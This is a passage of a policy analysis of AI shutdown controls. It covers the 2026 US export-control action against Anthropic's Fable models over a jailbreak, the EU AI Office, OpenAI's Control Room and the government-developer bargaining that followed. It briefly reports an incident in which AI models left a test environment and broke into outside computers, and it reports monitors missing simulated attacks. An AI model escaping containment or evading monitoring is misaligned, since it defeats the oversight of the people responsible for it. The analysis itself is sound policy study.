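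It is harder to say whether the bill would cover the OpenAI case. Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers only systems offered to others. But Hugging Face's computers were not part of the test, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that a released GPT model also took part. A court might accept that the incident moved outside the test once the models left their test environment.

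Suppose, though, that the department could have ordered Anthropic in June to suspend every foreign user's account. Anthropic would have had a tested way to suspend each account, but neither of them would have had a full list of foreign users. The department could have named a few, such as a company it suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. To find the rest, Anthropic would still have needed documents or confirmation from employers, which the bill doesn't require it to collect.

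The bill would have helped more if the government had been willing to restrict only one capability. If CISA had already required a graduated system, the department might have ordered Anthropic to send all cybersecurity questions to an older model while the company fixed its safeguards. The bill doesn't repeal or limit Commerce's export powers, so Commerce could still send a developer a letter like the one in June.

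### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand that the provider of a general-purpose AI model fix it or withdraw it. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it can ask the provider to take measures to meet its legal obligations. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

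These requests are closer to orders, because a provider that ignores one can face a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion would therefore risk up to €1.2 billion. The US bill's fine of $20 million a day would reach a similar sum in about two months.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Amendments to the AI Act that took effect days earlier did not change that date. They made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising an AI system when the same company makes both the system and the model it runs on, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. For example, one company makes both the Claude chatbot and the Claude models.

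According to the European Commission, the AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues and expects to use its formal powers only when these don't resolve its concerns. The Office can also get access to a model to evaluate it. If the provider offers commitments during a dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The provider then proposes the engineering, so officials don't have to design a control for a system they don't run.

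A jailbreak like the one in June could lead to a request under these rules before anyone was hurt, if an evaluation found the risk serious enough. But the evaluation and the dialogue would take time, and the Commission would be unlikely to send an order with a deadline the same evening.

The EU's powers apply to the European market rather than to nationality, so Anthropic could comply with an order to withdraw a model by geoblocking EU countries with controls it already has. If the Commission asked for a safeguard that Anthropic could not build, the company could leave the European market, as Apple withdrew its encryption setting from Britain. A recall would do much less to restrict access to open-weight models.

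### OpenAI's 35-second brake

Some developers are building stop controls without waiting for a law. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research computers. Once someone decides to stop a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI built the system so that output stops even if Control Room itself fails.

A regulator could write a figure like 35 seconds into a rule and check it with a stopwatch. But that figure measures only the last step, and half an hour may pass before the 35 seconds begin. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the wider procedure, in which a monitoring system alerts staff, who have to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

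Developers also can't identify what to stop as reliably as they can stop it. Axios reports that Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks through its own monitor ten times each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed half of the 40 in all ten. A law can easily require a company to stop a model within a minute of an order, but it can't get the company to catch attacks that nobody yet knows how to detect reliably.

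Control Room can stop one research experiment and leave another running, but it doesn't sort people. It covers OpenAI's research systems rather than the public's conversations with ChatGPT. If Anthropic had had the same system for its public service in June, it could have cut off Fable's users faster, but that would not have changed which users lost access.

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a more selective switch, which can halt a single request, session or AI agent, or a company's entire account, by blocking the credentials an agent needs to work. An operator that knows which agent is misbehaving can stop it without disturbing the others, but the switch does not help the operator find out whether the agent's owner is a foreign person.

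A government could also order chip makers to build controls. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid digital licence. Existing versions of this technology would need stronger protection against tampering, and the countries that make advanced chips would have to agree to build all of them this way. A licensed chip could stop a stolen or downloaded model from running, which the controls on a hosted service cannot do. But a chip in a data centre may serve thousands of people at once, and withdrawing its licence would stop the model for all of them.

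### Is the code speech?

Apple argued in 2016 that writing software is a form of speech, and that the order would force it to express something it disagreed with. The courts never ruled on the argument. US appeals courts treat computer code as speech, but they let governments regulate what code does. In 2001, for example, one appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from publishing a program for unlocking DVDs, because that order was aimed at what the program did.

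This objection seems weak against the core of the Kill Switch Act, because a duty to maintain an off switch mostly concerns how the software functions. It would be much stronger against an order to make a model refuse questions about a lawful subject, or to train it to give the government's preferred answers. Courts also have not settled whether a model's answers count as anyone's speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, early in a case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

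Users also have speech rights, which an identity check burdens. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages, probably the closest US precedent for forcing a service to sort the public by a personal characteristic. The ruling rested on the state's interest in keeping children from material they have no right to see. Adults of any nationality have a much stronger claim to a general-purpose tool for writing and research, so a nationality check could fare worse in court. A service may also withdraw instead of complying, as Pornhub did in Texas in 2024.

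### Could somebody else use the switch?

Intruders have used built-in controls against the people those controls were meant to protect. In 2004 and 2005, someone used wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's exchanges to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, US officials reported that hackers linked to China had broken into American phone companies and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance.

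The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a sweeping version of this charge in its headline. An attacker who got control of a kill switch could shut down AI systems that a hospital or power company depended on. Even a lawful order could interrupt their work, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern for business customers. The bill requires CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether customers could move to a backup, but these precautions don't help much if a customer has never tested its backup.

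The wiretap cases are an imperfect comparison, because a wiretap exists to reveal what people are saying. Someone who takes control of an off switch can cause an outage but doesn't learn what anyone typed. The comparison fits better as restrictions become more precise. To exclude foreign users, a provider would have to build a database of nationalities, and perhaps passports, which would be worth stealing. Keeping only the result of each check would reduce the danger, but an auditor might then have trouble confirming that the checks were done properly.

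### Who pays?

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives some idea of the resources controls can require. If monitoring took a fifth of a 100,000-chip cluster, 20,000 chips would be unavailable for other work. The 20% figure is for watching AI systems for dangerous behaviour, so it is a poor guide to the resources needed to check millions of identity documents or to build a simple off switch, which should take far less.

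Supporters of the Kill Switch Act expect the controls to pay for themselves. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in the sponsors' press release that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win more customers. That may be true of an off switch, since a bank might well demand one before letting an agent move money, but it is less plausible for a nationality check, because the developer would lose some customers.

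The bill exempts companies below a revenue threshold but provides no money for larger ones. Congress did set aside money for phone companies in 1994, and British law requires ministers to arrange a contribution to the cost of complying with a notice. A subsidy could cover a developer's engineers and computers, but it would not compensate users locked out by a faulty check.

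## What do governments and developers trade for cooperation?

No US law required Anthropic to build a precise restriction in June 2026, so the government had to bargain for one. It could threaten to stop the models completely, but any narrower restriction depended on Anthropic, which had the filters, the list of partners and the engineers who understood both.

### The threat of a shutdown

The Atlantic Council quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". The official had reason to make the controls look like a last resort, and Anthropic's side remembers a 90-minute ultimatum. But the remark fits the government's position that Friday, because officials wanted Fable 5 repaired or withdrawn and could do neither themselves. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted their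 requests, they could only back down or order a stop.

A threat like this works only if the developer believes it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model earns $20 million a day, a shutdown would last 18 days, and cooperating would cost the developer $90 million in staff, delays and lost customers. The shutdown would cost 18 × $20 million, or $360 million, so the developer does better by cooperating if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 90/360, or 25 per cent. Few developers would have put the chance that high before June, because the government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, as the law firm HSF Kramer points out. The June case gave all of them a precedent to consider.

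Carrying out the threat also hurts the government, because American companies lose the model along with foreign ones, and so do security teams that use it to find flaws in their own systems. Officials may have felt this loss themselves, since on 26 June Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for major firms and federal agencies while Fable stayed offline for the public.

Besides sales, Anthropic stood to lose some of its valuation and the federal contracts it relied on. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it had recently filed to sell shares to the public. Investors would presumably pay less for a company whose main product the government might turn off. RUSI adds that being a trusted government partner can be worth a lot commercially, which gives developers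 a reason to cooperate even when nobody threatens them.

The developer's main advantage is knowing what its systems can do. When Anthropic said it could not verify nationality in real time, officials had no quick way to check this. A company can exaggerate how hard a restriction is to build if it dislikes the restriction, or how well a fix works if it wants its model back online.

### The terms of 30 June

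Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in return for three promises from Anthropic, according to a letter that Reuters saw (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

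Anthropic published a longer version of its promises the same day. The last two columns of this table contain an assessment of how valuable each promise is.

| Anthropic's commitment | What the government gains | What Anthropic gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside official testers | Time to find flaws before release | Staff time, and some control over the release date |
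| Prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse | Knowledge of attacks that only the host can see | Information that officials could use against it |
| Joint research teams and a "significant compute allocation" | Testing capacity | Engineers and chips it could have used itself |
| Work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry | A way to compare developers | Little, if rivals meet the same standard |

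None of these terms requires Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. Commerce gave up the restriction it had ordered in exchange for earlier warnings and a stricter filter. That was probably a good trade for the government, because the filter applies to everyone, while a nationality check would have missed American criminals.

Anthropic's promises are vague, though, because it does not say how early the access will be or how much computing power it will provide. That would make it hard to prove whether the company had kept its promises, and the Commerce Department alone decides whether it has. Because the terms cover future models, Anthropic faces the same threat each time it releases one.

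Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, extended the threat to other developers at his hearing in July. Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers had now seen the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model, which BIS could use if developers didn't follow the route in the president's June executive order. That route is officially voluntary, but Kessler was in effect describing export controls as the penalty for declining it.

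A court might not uphold that penalty, since nobody has settled whether using a hosted model is an export. The threat can still work, because a developer that won its case after six months would already have lost most of the model's commercial life. HSF Kramer concludes from Anthropic's experience that negotiating may get a company a faster and better result than suing.

### The 2 June executive order

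President Trump signed the order ten days before the shutdown. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains, it told agencies to devise a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

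OpenAI had a similar experience before the framework existed. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reproduces. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and the model came out the next day.

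Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. RANE writes that the government vetted the partners, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was participating. OpenAI chose who got the model first if officials only received the names, but if officials could remove names, they were already running a licensing system for those 13 days.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 was far more precise and much less disruptive than the June order. Nobody had built a product on the model yet, so OpenAI didn't have to take it away from anyone or work out who its users were. It only had to start with a short list of users. A government that wants a narrow restriction therefore benefits most from a developer's cooperation before release.

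A White House official confirmed to CBS News on 3 August that the administration had finished its framework, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). They did not publish it, and one official said, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

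People briefed on the text described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would review each model, and the developer would have to keep it in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

The developer's employees would also have limited access to the model during the review. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this could stop a company from using its own unreleased model. The limit would fill a gap in earlier proposals for regulating AI, which often left out such internal use, but it also means developers give up more by cooperating. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after about 12 weeks, and a 30-day review would last more than a third of that time.

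The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covers and whether developers in the programme may share models with foreign governments. The administration also has a nonbinding accord with the leading developers. On 3 December, company leaders and the heads of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

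### Who checks the developer's work?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is the closest thing the government has to an independent check. It tests models under agreements with their developers, and how much it can verify depends on what information it needs.

| Question | What CAISI would need |
|---|---|
| Does a reported jailbreak work on the public model? | An ordinary account |
| What can the model do with its safeguards off? | Special access from the developer |
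| Do customers get the version that CAISI tested? | Repeated tests of the public service, or access to the developer's systems |
| How many harmless requests does the filter block? | The developer's logs, and people to judge a sample |
| Has the developer reported every serious jailbreak? | Its internal records and staff |
| How long would a nationality check take to build? | Engineers who know the system |

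CAISI can answer only the first of these questions and part of the third without help. Anthropic has promised staff and computing power, which should let CAISI answer more, but official testers would then rely on the company they are testing. The arrangement could still produce honest results, but it would work less well in a dispute, when the company might stop helping.

The Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. CAISI also has no power to restrict a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal to make CAISI's tests mandatory before release and found that the agency still couldn't block a launch. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to test every new model in time. Because there are about five leading developers,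 the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Developers and researchers may also tell a tester less if it reports to an enforcer. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to a restriction. RUSI reports similar reluctance in Europe, where developers hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. After June, a researcher who finds a jailbreak has to consider that telling an official could lead to the model being taken offline for everyone.

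Kessler and Anthropic have each cited CAISI to support their side of the June dispute. Both might be right, because a model that is dangerous in principle can still be well protected.

### The Pentagon's opposite worry

A developer that can cut off a foreign user can also cut off its own government, or change the model its government relies on. The Commerce Department wanted Anthropic to use its control over Claude more aggressively, while the Pentagon treated that control as a danger.

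In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon also ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk. The judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk.

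The worry is reasonable, since a commander planning an operation can't have a supplier altering the software halfway through or refusing a request because of a rule in its contract. But nearly every company that hosts software can change it remotely. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves government contractors unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk. The CCIA represents technology companies, some of which sell to the government, so it has an interest in a narrower rule.

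Critics also dispute how the judges read the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that they relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation.

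The September ruling still stood in late November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

If the ruling survives, it weakens developers' position in other negotiations. A company that builds finer controls to satisfy Commerce gives the Pentagon more evidence that the company can interfere with its customers. It can reduce this conflict by giving the military a separate copy that the company can't change without permission, but it can then no longer enforce its own limits on that copy. A developer also has less leverage by refusing when a competitor will accept the government's terms. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI signed its own contract for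 classified work the day after the government's action against Anthropic.

### Speed and its price

Private negotiation can be quick. Anthropic and Commerce settled their dispute in 18 days, and OpenAI went from a limited preview to a public launch in 13. A formal rule with public comment usually takes months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Privacy also lets the parties discuss a working jailbreak without showing attackers how to use it. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

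But the June order shows the risk of acting quickly. Officials used the export controls before they had settled what they wanted, and the confusion hurt customers. Two weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a powerful model approved. Both the right-leaning foundation and the left-leaning Center for American Progress describe the result as de facto licensing.

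Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party, but not his opponents, early access to a new model before an election. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that can delay a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may output. Neither offers evidence that this has happened, though an unpublished procedure might leave none.

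The leading developers have had more say in the framework than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Many of those developers have no model powerful enough to review, but any that are deciding whether to train one still need to know where the threshold is.

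Informal cooperation also leaves each company to decide which customers are a security risk, and their decisions differ. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal. Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude such subsidiaries, but a restriction that only one company applies mostly sends customers to its competitors.

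Foreign governments are not part of these negotiations. Sobhan reports that after the June order, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. RUSI describes a group of British companies planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and a national programme in Singapore that builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Some of these projects began before June, and RUSI doubts that they will bring real independence. But foreign hospitals and banks now have a practical reason to keep a second supplier, and if that supplier is Chinese, the United States will have even less control over what they use.

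### Proposed remedies

The Atlantic Council wants Commerce to publish its criteria for restricting a model. The criteria would cover which abilities trigger a review, what separates a fixable bug from an emergency, how much notice developers get and how they can appeal. Technical details could stay classified. A developer might train a model to score just below a published threshold, but developers need to see the threshold to prepare for it. If Anthropic had known in May that Commerce might limit a model to approved organisations, it could have had a list of organisations ready.

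The council also wants Congress to require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before an emergency order, with a copy to the relevant committees within 48 hours. This requirement would have made officials state what the Fable jailbreak let people do. But the standard seems too strict for the most dangerous cases. Nobody had publicly reported an attack using Fable when Lutnick sent his letter, and a government shouldn't have to wait for one if a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A finding of serious and imminent risk, with the evidence attached, would be a better test.

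Under the same proposal, emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. The June controls lasted 18 days, so that limit would not have ended them sooner. A seven-day limit would have put more pressure on officials, though it might also have tempted Anthropic to wait for the order to expire.

Separating the tester from the enforcer looks more useful. The council suggests that CAISI review models and that BIS act only on a written CAISI finding. Kessler already attributes the June assessment to CAISI, so the government would mainly have to put its reasoning in writing and make enforcement depend on it. To keep companies sharing information, the council would not base review thresholds on what they volunteer. That will be difficult, because most information about misuse of a hosted model comes from its host.

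An executive order could introduce much of this, but the next president could cancel it. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The AI Kill Switch Act is one early attempt at such a law.

In June, Amodei called for compulsory testing of frontier models, along the lines of aviation safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

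Of the principles listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), "Embedded Evaluators With Employee-Like Access" is the most relevant to access. An evaluator working inside Anthropic in June could have told officials within hours whether the company could sort users by nationality and what the jailbreak had exposed. Evaluators might grow too friendly with the staff they work beside, so the government would need to rotate them and let them report directly to CAISI. The rest of the plan mostly concerns how developers train and release models. It does not specify when Commerce may cut off a class of users or how much notice to give.

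Amodei's rivals and critics object to letting him write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to an earlier essay in September, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow down. Axios reported that David Sacks, the presidential adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford evaluators and audits more easily than small ones. But embedded evaluators would also take away some of Anthropic's bargaining power, because officials would no longer have to accept the company's word about what it can and can't do.
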